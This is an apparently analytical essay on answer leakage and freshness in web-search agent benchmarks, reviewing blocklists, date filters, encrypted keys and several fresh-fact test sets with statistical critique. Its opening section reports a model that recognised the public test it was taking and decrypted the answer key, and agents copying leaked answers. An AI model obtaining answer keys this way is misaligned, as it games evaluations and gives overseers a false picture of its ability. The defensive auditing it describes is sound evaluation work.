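The simplest defence is a blocklist, which keeps an agent's tools from accessing certain addresses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, lists 27 patterns that the company blocked for Humanity's Last Exam. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 listed 73. The additions include mirrors of Hugging Face, web archives, a translation service and more individual pages. As the list's growth illustrates, the method's main weakness is that somebody has to notice a leak before it can be blocked. Blocking whole sites also removes pages unrelated to the test.

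Anthropic therefore also had a model review every transcript from Humanity's Last Exam, and marked answers wrong where contamination was confirmed. After improving its detection, the company found three more cases for Opus 4.6 that the review had missed, and lowered the model's score on that test from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, three further cases lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that a model had identified the public test it was taking and obtained the answers (OECD, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key*, 2026).

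Marking such cases wrong can lower the score too much. When several copies of Opus 4.6 worked together on BrowseComp, the improved check flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points. Running the questions again is fairer, although it gives the agents a second attempt.

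Han and colleagues recommend using several imperfect filters together, and some testers now do. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build their own solutions to large workloads, blocked pages that led to the test's answers. Because the blocklist might have gaps, a judge model also examined the records of all 60 runs. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) used GAIA questions whose answers are public, so it audited the agent's steps and conservatively estimated how much leaks could have changed the score.

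Outsiders often can't do such audits on commercial agents. Wang and colleagues could see only the final answers, summaries and visited addresses of the commercial agents they tested. Publishing full logs would help, but Han and colleagues point out that they can spread a test's questions and answers to new places on the web.

### Date filters

A date filter needs no list of known leaks, but it can let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested date filters on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, restricting searches to the time before each question opened and collecting about 100 pages per question. At least one page directly gave the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A judge model made these assessments, and it agreed fairly well with human annotators.

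Some pages had changed since their official date. A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article had nothing new in it, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages reported a wrong date for their last update. Others revealed the answer by omission, such as a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

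The ranking of search results can also leak information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search for "October 7", restricted to dates before 2022, that prominently returned articles about conflict in the Middle East. The date was not associated with that conflict until 2023, so later events probably influenced the ranking.

These studies looked for later news, not copied answer keys, which are surely much rarer. An agent that opens ten pages will also run into fewer leaks than one that opens a hundred. Date filters worked better for recent cutoffs. About 46% of the pages Google returned for 2021 cutoffs contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. An old page with a new comment that quotes a test question would still get past the filter, as the missile database did. Searching stored, dated copies of the web avoids most of this,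 but neither stored copies nor date filters suit a question about what is on at the museum today.

### Gates, encryption and private keys

Test makers can also make the answer key harder to get by gating the dataset, so that users must register or accept conditions before downloading it. One careless user can still undo the gate for everyone by uploading an ungated copy. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were both gated on Hugging Face, but ungated copies uploaded by other users caused the contamination that Han and colleagues measured. Some uploaders had also removed the canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers recognise a test and remove it from their training data.

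Encryption keeps web crawlers and casual readers from picking up the answers by accident. *QuArch* (2025), a test on computer architecture, combines it with gated access. Its software stores the solutions in encrypted files and decrypts them only in the computer's memory. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that encryption fails if the private key gets out. The solutions to a public test are especially hard to keep secret, because everyone who wants to grade responses needs some way to read them and can then post them in plain text.

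A stronger option is to publish the questions, keep the answers private, and have a trusted organisation do the grading. An agent then can't find an official answer key, although people can still work out the answers and post them. *QuArch* goes further and never releases some of its questions, and researchers must submit their models for testing on these to appear on its leaderboard. However, *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that outsiders who can't see the tasks find it harder to interpret why a score changed.

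Testing a company's model on private questions normally requires the tester to trust the developer with the questions, or the developer to trust the tester with the model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses encryption and secure hardware to keep both private. In the method's first live use, testers ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private sets of safety prompts. Questions for a web-search agent would be harder to keep private this way, because the agent has to send parts of each question to a search engine.

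Testers can also leak questions. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* compared 365 test questions with about 30,000 user messages that supplied training data for a company's product. Four of the messages contained test questions that people had typed in while trying out the product.

### Copied keys and changing answers

All these defences try to keep a fixed answer away from the agent, but a test can also use questions that have no fixed answer. *EnigmaForge* (2026) generates new puzzle stories by program, so there is nothing to keep secret. Time-varying questions have a similar advantage even though their wording stays the same, and Han and colleagues suggest using them in future tests. For example, a copied answer to Zhou and colleagues' question about performances in Beijing would have been out of date within a day.

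How well this works depends on how fast the answers change. If the imaginary museum replaces its main exhibition every 26 weeks, a one-week-old key will still be right about 96% of the time, and a 13-week-old key half the time. A tester can measure the remaining risk by grading last month's key against the current answers, as if an agent had submitted it. The score is what an agent could have earned by copying the old key. If it is high, the answers change too slowly to offer much protection.

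Some leaks persist no matter how fast the answers change. If the testers publish the program that computes the answers, an agent may find it and run it, or see which web page the program reads and follow the same steps. A published list of the pages and steps that lead to the answer (a solution path) is nearly as useful. In both cases the agent gives today's correct answer, so comparing it with an up-to-date answer key won't reveal the leak.

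Such a leak helps an agent very little with the question about the museum's current exhibitions, because any agent would think of looking at the museum's website. It helps much more if the hard part is discovering that some obscure public register has the information. Testers can keep the programs and solution paths private until they retire the questions, but until then outsiders can't check the programs and paths for mistakes. If testers publish them, they need to add the pages they appear on to the blocklist, and anyone reviewing the logs has to look for copied methods as well as copied answers.

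## Questions written by people from facts under 90 days old

A test can use questions about facts too recent for models to have learned, instead of hiding its answers. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 such questions, all written and checked by people. Researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu published it in May 2026, after their experiments on older tests suggested that models depended on intrinsic knowledge.

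### Choosing recent events

The researchers started with six public databases that date every entry. These cover world news (GDELT), films and television (The Movie Database), video games (RAWG), software security flaws (the US National Vulnerability Database), sports matches (TheSportsDB) and earthquakes (the US Geological Survey). They dropped any event whose main facts someone could have worked out from information more than 90 days old. Developers usually take longer than that to collect new text and train a model on it.

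News that makes headlines can reach a model faster, so the next filter scored events for obscurity. For GDELT, the noisiest source, a language model rated each article by the size of its audience, the fame of the people or organisations in it, and its impact on society. The researchers kept about 1,000 of 459,000 articles, discarding junk pages and global headlines. A film got the highest obscurity score if it had at most 20 user votes, a very low popularity rating and no box-office revenue.

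For some sources, the score was closer to a measure of importance, so it favored well-known events. Sports events gained points for being finals or drawing more than 50,000 spectators, and earthquakes gained the most points for reaching magnitude 7.

The last filter removed events whose answers might change within the 90 days, such as running box-office totals, league standings and chart positions.

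### Writing and checking the questions

Before writing questions, each annotator had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. Annotators then researched an event and wrote a question with one short answer. The answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question's text, and at least one clue had to rest on a fact from the past 90 days. Annotators recorded every page they used so others could retrace their steps.

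A separate team then checked that the answer, and no other, fitted every clue. To find rival answers, the researchers had four search agents attempt each question eight times, and the team compared every candidate with the clues by hand. This is a sensible remedy for the main weakness of working backwards from an answer, although the agents could still miss a rival as obscure as the intended answer.

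To check difficulty, three more people tried to answer each question using web search. If any of them solved it within 30 minutes, the researchers dropped the question. This was stricter than BrowseComp's check, which gave one person ten minutes.

In the last check, verifiers listed every page in the evidence that was less than 90 days old and searched for older pages with the same information. If they could replace all the recent pages, they discarded the question. Three people carried out each of these checks independently, and a fourth resolved disagreements. In the paper's illustration, one verifier fails a question because a cited page no longer loads, and the fourth person looks for the same fact elsewhere.

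### An eight-minute film

*LiveBrowseComp* follows one question through this process. The question began with an entry in The Movie Database for *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film with a British release date of March 2, 2026. It asks for the title of an art film about diaspora and the search for "home", whose director also plays the lead and which two production companies made together. One company is named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero, and the other has a five-letter name that suggests independent creative projects.

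A model can resolve some of the clues from memory, since the method is zero-based budgeting and the company's page about its name dates from 2020. But it has to search for the film on which the two companies collaborated. The pages about the film date from February and March 2026, so an earlier model's training data can't include the title. The verifiers had to look for older pages that gave the film's title, release date or director.

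The date check tests whether older pages can replace the recent ones, but not whether a solver needs the recent ones to reach the answer. For example, another published question asks for a software product that has a security flaw, takes its name from a term for labour, and comes from a Canadian company with a word for a nesting bird in its name. The answer is WorkTime. The flaw is the recent fact, but someone who identifies the company from the other clues can find the product's name without learning about the flaw. This gap doesn't seem to have helped models much, since every model scored below 2% on the test without search tools.

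### Scores with search

The researchers gave 11 models the same search tools and ran each question four times. The table shows avg@4 and each model's rank on the two tests.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 | 2 to 1 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 | 1 to 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 | 3 to 3 |
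| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 5 to 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 | 7 to 5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 | 11 to 6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 6 to 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 8 to 9 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 10 to 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 | 9 to 11 |

Scores ranged from 28.0 to 43.2, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its table range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average 28.6.

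The same three models lead both tests. The biggest changes are lower down, where DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth and GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek v3.2 climbed to the top, but it came second even among the open models. With 335 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of up to 2.7 points, so many neighbours in the table could easily swap places. DeepSeek v3.2's lead over GLM 5.1 might be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point swing from BrowseComp, where DeepSeek v3.2 trailed by 16.6 points.

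The figures give little support to *LiveBrowseComp*'s suggestion that scores fell most for the models whose older scores depended most on memory. MiniMax M2.5 could answer more than twice as many BrowseComp questions without tools as GLM 5.0, but its score fell only two points more.

*EvoBrowseComp*, another test of fresh facts, ranked the four models it shares with *LiveBrowseComp* in exactly the reverse order: GLM 5.0, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *EvoBrowseComp* allowed only 40 tool calls per question, and the DeepSeek V4 models often ran out, whereas *LiveBrowseComp* allowed 250 steps. The step limit may therefore affect an agent's rank as much as the freshness of the questions does.

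### Lost memory or harder searches?

The researchers attribute the drop in scores to agents being less able to answer from memory, and they ran a human control to support this. People who had not written any of the questions tried some from each test using only web search, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, in about the same time. If the new questions were harder to research, people should have solved fewer of them.

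This is the best evidence for the researchers' explanation, but it is less precise than it looks. The paper doesn't say how many questions people tried. If they tried 100 from each test, the 95% interval for the difference in solve rates would extend about 13 points either way. People and agents may also find different things difficult. A person who reaches a small film company's website can look around it, whereas the agents relied on one search service and a tool that summarised each page.

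The closed-book scores can be used to estimate roughly how much of Kimi K2.5's drop memory can explain. The model could answer 19.7% of BrowseComp questions from memory and scored 60.6% with search. Even if it got every remembered question right, it must have answered at least (60.6 − 19.7) / (100 − 19.7), or 51%, of the others. It scored 30.5% on the new questions, where it remembered almost nothing. Losing its remembered answers therefore explains at most 10 points of the 30-point drop, the difference between 60.6% and 51%.

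The same calculation for GLM 5.0, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gives minimum scores of 48% to 58% on the questions they didn't remember, but they scored 28.5% to 38.3% on the new test. MiniMax is the exception, with a minimum of 29% and a score of 28.0%, so losing remembered answers could explain its entire drop. The closed-book figures come from BrowseComp-Plus and count lucky guesses as memory, so the calculation probably overstates how much of the drop memory can explain.

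*DeepStress* (2026) offers some further evidence that agents can answer few of these questions from memory alone. When every relevant document contained false information, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell almost to zero, while agents still answered many questions from HotpotQA, an older test. However, the false documents may have misled agents that would otherwise have remembered the answer.

For most of the models, something besides the loss of memorized answers lowered the scores. It could still be the loss of a weaker kind of memory. An agent that doesn't know the answer to a BrowseComp question may know half the actors in it and use them to choose better queries. Gu and colleagues' experiment with invented names found that memory helps in roughly this way. But several features of the new test could also have made searching harder.

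**Slow indexing.** Search engines may not yet have found a page that is a few weeks old, or may rank it poorly, and few other pages will repeat what it contains. *EvoBrowseComp* reports that fresh facts appear much less often on the web than older ones. But recency alone needn't be a problem. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) asked agents directly whether public figures who had recently died were still alive. At high reasoning effort, the agents were right at least 96.5% of the time in nearly all configurations. Far more web pages mention the death of a well-known person than the release of an eight-minute film, so we can infer little from this result about facts that are both recent and obscure.

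Testers could measure the effect of indexing by running the same models on the same questions six months later. The models' weights would not have changed, so any improvement would have to come from the web. Testers would need to check the logs for leaked answers, which would also raise the scores.

The different mix of subjects probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy from BrowseComp. BrowseComp doesn't draw on these six databases, and some of their subjects seem harder than others. Averaged over the 11 models, accuracy ranged from 29% in science and technology to 47% in sports among the five subjects with published scores. These figures are noisy. Kimi K2.5 scored 66.7% in sports and its successor K2.6 scored 33.3%, which suggests there were few sports questions. Still, the models averaged 64% on BrowseComp, 17 points higher than their average in sports, the easiest subject.

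The obscurity filter keeps facts out of models' memories by choosing events that few people wrote about, but this also leaves fewer pages for an agent to find. Accuracy was highest in sports, one of the subjects where the filter favoured big events. This fits the idea that obscurity makes searching harder, although match results may also be easy to look up for other reasons.

To help separate these effects, annotators could write questions about events from the same databases, with the same obscurity scores, but from five years earlier. If agents did much better on these, the cause would be memory or recency, and closed-book runs would help distinguish the two. If the older questions were just as hard, the cause would be obscurity or the subjects.

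**Long searches.** Each agent could hold 256,000 tokens of text and could not summarise earlier steps when it ran out of room. On BrowseComp, agents finished a cluster of questions after very few searches. That cluster largely disappeared on the new test, and searches became longer. The researchers see this as a sign of real exploration, but harder questions would also lengthen searches, and longer searches are more likely to hit the token limit. The way testers set up an agent can also greatly affect its score. *Bathys* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 83.4 on BrowseComp, 22 points above its score here.

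### Do scores on older tests still predict the ranking?

*LiveBrowseComp* argues that a model's rank on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it searches for new facts. As evidence, it reports that across the 11 models, BrowseComp scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with scores on BrowseComp's Chinese counterpart but 0.53 with scores on the new test. (The scores in the paper's table give 0.58 instead of 0.53.) The correlation between ranks drops less, from 0.87 to 0.74.

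Eleven models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The usual way to find a 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With 11 models that is 0.35, so the interval extends 0.69 either side of z. Converting the ends back gives 0.36 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.79, and −0.10 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.53. These intervals overlap across most of their length.

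Both correlations use the same models and the same BrowseComp scores, so overlapping intervals don't establish whether the correlations differ. Williams's test, which accounts for this, gives a p-value of about 0.18, meaning a difference this large would occur fairly often by chance even if the two true correlations were equal. The 11 models also provide less independent information than 11 unrelated models would, because some belong to the same family, such as the two GLMs and the two Kimis.

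The fall is mostly due to one model, DeepSeek v3.2. Without it, the correlation between BrowseComp and the new test rises to 0.81, while the correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart drops to 0.74. So for the other ten models, BrowseComp scores predict scores on fresh questions at least as well as they predict scores on the fixed Chinese test.

Humanity's Last Exam is an even better predictor, although it isn't mainly a search test. The models' scores on it (with tools) have a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on the new test, though the interval is again wide (0.55 to 0.96). Stronger models may simply do better on both. The results for these 11 models don't show that fixed tests in general have stopped predicting how well agents find new facts.

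### New facts with fixed answers

These questions use new facts, but their answers are meant to stay the same. The title of the eight-minute film will not change, so the question about it is time-bounded and will eventually become an ordinary static question. Closed-book runs of each new model can track this change. If a model scores well above 2% without tools, some of its score with tools probably comes from memory too.

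Copies of the test may spread its answers sooner. The researchers host the test on Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues found copies of other tests. The researchers also printed three of the questions with answers in their paper. The developers of *Bathys* blocked Hugging Face when they tested their own search agent, and blocking it makes sense here too.

A few answers could also become outdated, because the filter for changing answers covered only the next 90 days. One published question depends on a gap of 0.7 points between the severity scores of two security flaws. If either score later changes in the database, the clue will no longer fit.

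The scores are already old. The highest BrowseComp score in the table is 77.3, while the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from November, lists scores between 87.5 and 93.8 for recent models. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published scores for newer agents on the fresh questions, or a renewed set of questions. The researchers say they keep archived snapshots, which would let them replace questions without losing the old ones, but they give no schedule.

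They acknowledge that relying on trained people makes the test expensive to extend. The difficulty check alone took at least an hour and a half per question, because three people each had to try for 30 minutes and fail. For the 335 questions that survived, that comes to about 500 hours, or roughly $4,800 at the annotators' rate of about $9.60 an hour. Writing the questions, running the other checks and working on questions that were rejected would add to this, and all of the work would have to be repeated for every new set.

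## Questions generated automatically from news and database changes

Testers were automating the collection of fresh questions before search agents became common. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) took about 30 multiple-choice questions each week from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week, and gave systems until the next batch to answer them. LiveBench later collected newly released problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning, and *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) generated questions from facts that had changed in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Neither LiveBench nor AntiLeakBench was designed for search agents, and AntiLeakBench gives the model a Wikipedia article that contains the answer.

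Wu and colleagues point out that a new question can still ask about an old fact. In the week Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, for example, a quiz asked what year the browser came out. Kasai and colleagues estimate that about 12% of their questions didn't need recent information. GPT-3 got 45% of the first year's questions right without searching and 67% with Google results, although random guessing among four options would get 25%.

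AntiLeakBench avoids this problem by using the start dates that Wikidata attaches to many facts. A program finds a fact that replaced an older one after the model's cutoff, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, and generates a question about the new value. Human checkers found 97% of the benchmark's answers to single-step questions correct. Models commonly did worse on facts from after their cutoffs, even when given the article.

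### Questions from clusters of news articles

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) starts from Wikipedia's daily list of major world events. GPT-4.1 turns each event's summary into a search query, and a search engine looks for articles from about 100 news outlets, published from three days before the event to eleven days after it. Any news articles that Wikipedia cites are added to the results. GPT-4.1 then removes any that aren't about the event, which leaves about five articles per event.

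GPT-5.1 reads the articles, drafts several questions and picks the best one. The question has to combine facts from more than one article and have a short answer that is unlikely to change. If the articles don't support such a question, the model skips the event. One example in its instructions is a question about the total number of payloads that two lunar landers carried on a SpaceX launch in January 2025. An agent has to find the number for each lander and add them to get 16.

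GPT-5.1 then answers the question again from the same articles, and the program keeps the question only if the two answers agree. In a last automatic check, the model compares the question with a reworded version of the rules. Because one model does all of this, the checks will miss any mistake it makes consistently. Zhang and colleagues chose not to use a different model as the checker because the others read the articles less accurately and would have rejected too many hard questions.

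One of the researchers then reviewed questions until 200 had passed, rejecting about 15% of those the automatic checks had approved. An outside researcher reviewed 100 questions, rejected 19%, and agreed with the first reviewer on 92% of the 100. So roughly one in six of the automatically approved questions has some fault.

The table shows scores on the 200 reviewed questions, which cover events in November and December 2025. In the shared setup, each model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages.

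| Model | No search | Shared search setup | Developer's own search service |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 84.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 82.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 74.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 60.5 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0 | 48.0 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0 | 27.0 | – |

Scores ranged from 11%, for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, to 90%. Much of this spread comes from how well a model works with the setup. Kimi K2 Thinking failed to call its tools in the right format on 44% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored twice as high in the shared setup as with Anthropic's own search service, while GPT-5.2 scored higher with OpenAI's service than in the shared setup.

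Agents scored higher when allowed seven searches than when allowed one, but the improvement was not as consistent as Zhang and colleagues say. Raising the limit from five to seven lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 82.0% to 67.0% and GPT-4.1's from 72.5% to 66.5%. An agent doesn't have to use its extra searches, so these drops probably reflect tool problems or variation between runs.

The researchers also argue that the unreviewed questions are good enough to use, because six models scored about the same on the full test set of 340 questions as on the 200 reviewed ones. But the reviewed questions make up 59% of the full set, so the two scores could hardly differ much. If both models below did equally well on the reviewed questions both times, Gemini 3 Pro must have got about 73% of the other 140 right, compared with 60.5% of the reviewed ones, and GPT-4.1 about 64%, compared with 72.5%.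 The standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so some of the gap is noise. The six models ranked in the same order on both sets.

Without search, nine models scored between 3.5% and 21.5%. The researchers read the correct answers and found that models had sometimes inferred them. When asked which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock, for example, several guessed the CIA because of its history of covert operations. The scores are still low compared with those on FreshQA, where Gemini 3 Pro got 74.3% without search. FreshQA's questions stay fixed while people update the answers.

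When systems fail on news questions, they often haven't found the right article. In the first six weeks of RealTime QA, Kasai and colleagues judged that 34% of the best system's answers were wrong because the search failed and 13% because the system misread the text; the rest were correct. In a later test of six models by researchers at Stanford and the company Together AI, described in *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, finding relevant reports was again the main weakness.

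### Questions from changes in a database

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two copies of Wikidata, from May and August 2025. Wikidata stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ICLR 2026, country, Brazil" for the location of a machine-learning conference. LiveSearchBench collects facts that appear only in the later copy or whose object has changed. It drops uninformative relations (such as links to images), names that could refer to several things, and contradictory entries.

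It then writes questions at three levels of difficulty. A level 1 question asks for a single fact, such as the country where ICLR 2026 will take place. Level 2 adds conditions until only one answer fits, as in "Which football player has played for Real Madrid, Juventus, and Al Nassr?" Level 3 makes one condition vaguer, so that Al Nassr becomes "a Saudi Arabian club", and adds another to keep the answer unique. At every level, the program keeps a question only if a database query returns exactly one answer.

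Comparing two copies of Wikidata finds facts that are new to Wikidata, but some of these are old facts that volunteers have only recently added. The answer to the football question, for example, is Cristiano Ronaldo, who had joined the last of the three clubs by early 2023, so a model trained in 2024 could answer it without searching. AntiLeakBench's start dates would filter out most of these old facts.

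Similarly, the uniqueness check guarantees that only one answer fits in Wikidata, but other answers may fit in the real world. If a lesser-known player's entry leaves out one of his clubs, the database query won't find him, but an agent searching the web might. Five doctoral researchers reviewed the questions' reasoning paths and confirmed the final set, but checking a path from the clues to the intended answer doesn't rule out other answers.

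The final set has 300 questions from 2025 and 300 that the same program made from changes in late 2021. *LiveSearchBench* tested only small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over the three levels.

| Method | 2021 questions | 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 20.9 | 7.0 |
| Standard retrieval, which supplies up to three passages | 52.8 | 26.6 |
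| Search-R1, which trains the model to search | 54.8 | 28.4 |

*LiveSearchBench* concludes that search helped substantially more on the 2025 questions than on the 2021 ones. The relative gain was larger, as retrieval multiplied the score by 3.8 on the 2025 questions and by 2.5 on the 2021 ones. But retrieval added fewer points on the 2025 questions, 20 compared with 32. Averaged over all four models, it added 15 points on the 2025 questions and 23 on the 2021 ones.

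The newer facts seem to have been harder to find as well as less familiar. Even if Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered every 2021 question it remembered, it must have used retrieval to answer about 40% of the others correctly. It scored only 27% overall on the 2025 questions, although these may also happen to be harder in other ways. Most models showed the same pattern on *LiveBrowseComp*'s hand-written questions.

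The levels didn't always match the real difficulty either. On the 2025 questions, Qwen2.5-14B with Search-R1 got 29% of the single-fact questions right but 38% of the level 2 ones. *LiveSearchBench* suggests that the single-fact questions were often about obscure or brand-new subjects with few pages about them, and that the extra conditions in level 2 questions gave the search engine more to match.

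### Three agents that write questions together

*EvoBrowseComp* aims to produce questions as hard as BrowseComp's without human writers. Its developers at Tencent first had DeepSeek V3.2 search for people, organisations, products and events recently in the news, which gave about 50,000 starting points in 50 subject areas. Three agents, all running on the same model, then turn a starting point into a question.

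The first agent collects facts from the web, preferring ones from January 1, 2026 or later. It then writes a question whose final answer depends on a fact from that period, and disguises the names, dates and places in the question. The other clues can use older facts because there aren't enough new ones to build a long question.

The second agent looks for confirmation of each new fact on other websites and drops any that seem unreliable. It also drops older facts that it considers too well known, since these would let a solver guess part of the chain. It uses memory rather than search to judge how well known a fact is.

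The third agent turns the question into a graph, in which each point is a person, thing or attribute and each line is a step of reasoning. Ordinary graph software can then find clues that don't connect to the rest of the question and shortcuts that let a solver skip steps. The agent uses these findings to give the first agent instructions for the next version. The process repeats for at least five rounds, until the graph has five or more lines and no disconnected clues or shortcuts.

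Next, six models each try every finished question three times. If more than 80% of the 18 attempts give the same wrong answer, the developers discard the question, because it probably has a second valid answer. This is an easy way to catch wrong answer keys, but it may also remove questions that a test of fresh knowledge ought to keep, where agents agree on a wrong answer because they all found the same outdated page. The developers also discard questions that all six models get right.

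People reviewed half of the 800 questions. The supporting facts were entirely correct for 94.2% of these, and 90.8% were clear and matched their facts. 87.8% passed every check, which suggests that around 100 of the 800 have a fault. The true number is probably higher, because the reviewers worked from the list of facts and didn't search for other answers that might fit. *LiveBrowseComp* did compare rival answers by hand.

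Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 46.2% on the 400 English questions and 38.3% on the 400 Chinese ones. Without tools, it scored 9.0% and 14.0%. Human solvers with a web browser answered 22% within two hours. A higher reasoning setting sometimes lowered a model's score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% on the English questions at its high setting but 16.5% at its maximum, where it used all 40 of its tool calls on three-quarters of those questions.

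DeepSeek V3.2 scored 84.5% on LiveNewsBench, 37.6% on LiveBrowseComp and 23.0% on the English half of EvoBrowseComp. All three tests use recent facts, so freshness alone can't explain such different scores. LiveNewsBench asks about events that made world news, and DeepSeek needed only about three searches per question. The other two tests use facts that few people wrote about or that take a long chain of clues to find. A low score on fresh questions may therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent handles new information.

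### Changes that the request doesn't mention

All the questions so far tell the agent what to look up, but someone planning a trip to Normandy probably won't ask whether each museum is open. Phukan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. The model found the closure when they asked about the museum, but included the museum as an afternoon stop when they asked for a five-day itinerary.

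BlindToChange, their test from October 2026, measures this difference with two questions about each event. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on March 5, 2026. The direct question is whether Hoare is alive. The indirect one is which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages, and it doesn't mention Hoare. An agent passes the direct question if it states that Hoare has died, and the indirect one if it doesn't recommend him.

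Phukan and colleagues used Wikidata to find 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from public office between February and June 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote five indirect requests for each event. A request counted for a model only if that model, without search, recommended the person in all three attempts. This step is meant to ensure that a model that later leaves the person out has discovered the change. The researchers then gave each model up to 200 requests of each type with search turned on. A judge model graded the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with at least 98.5% of its decisions.

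The table shows the results at high reasoning effort for the six models that have their own search tools.

| Model | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Gap for deaths | Gap for offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 27.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 16.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
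| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 17.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the gap as up to 27.5 points, but this is the median for deaths, and two models had larger gaps. The largest was 70 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort with a search tool the researchers supplied. The gaps may be smaller for offices because models treat officeholders as likely to change and so are more likely to check.

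The researchers sorted the failures by cause, using their own search tool so that they could see every query. For deaths, at least 75% of the failures in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level involved no search that could have revealed the death. For offices, a median of 50% of failures came from agents that never searched directly for whether the person still held the post. These failures occurred even though the prompt gave the current date and told agents to search for any fact that might have changed.

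For example, when asked for British artists who could make a new digital landscape, Qwen3.7-Max made four searches about iPad art and recommended David Hockney, who had died in June 2026. Other agents checked whether someone was alive but still got it wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025", found reports of the car-parts maker's 104th birthday, and missed his death in February 2026. GLM-5.1 retrieved a headline announcing the death of the former quarterback Craig Morton and recommended him anyway.

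More reasoning effort helped most models, mainly by making them search. On 200 death requests given to five models, GPT-5.4 at low effort did not search on 58.5% of them and scored 26.0%. At high effort it almost always searched and scored 90.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 at high effort did not search on 23% of its requests, but got 78% right when it searched at least twice. Forcing it to search every time might help less than this suggests, because it may have searched when it was already uncertain.

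Some of the indirect passes are probably due to luck. If a model recommends a certain person in 80% of its answers, it has a 51% chance of doing so three times in a row (0.8³), which would put the request in the test. When the model answers again, there is a 20% chance that it leaves the person out without having discovered anything. The indirect scores are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, and the real gaps larger.

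Luck could also explain part of the benefit of reasoning effort. The researchers selected the requests at low effort, and a model that reasons for longer may suggest different people even without searching. They could measure this by running the same requests without search at both effort levels and counting how often each model left the person out.

### Facts that may not be new to the model

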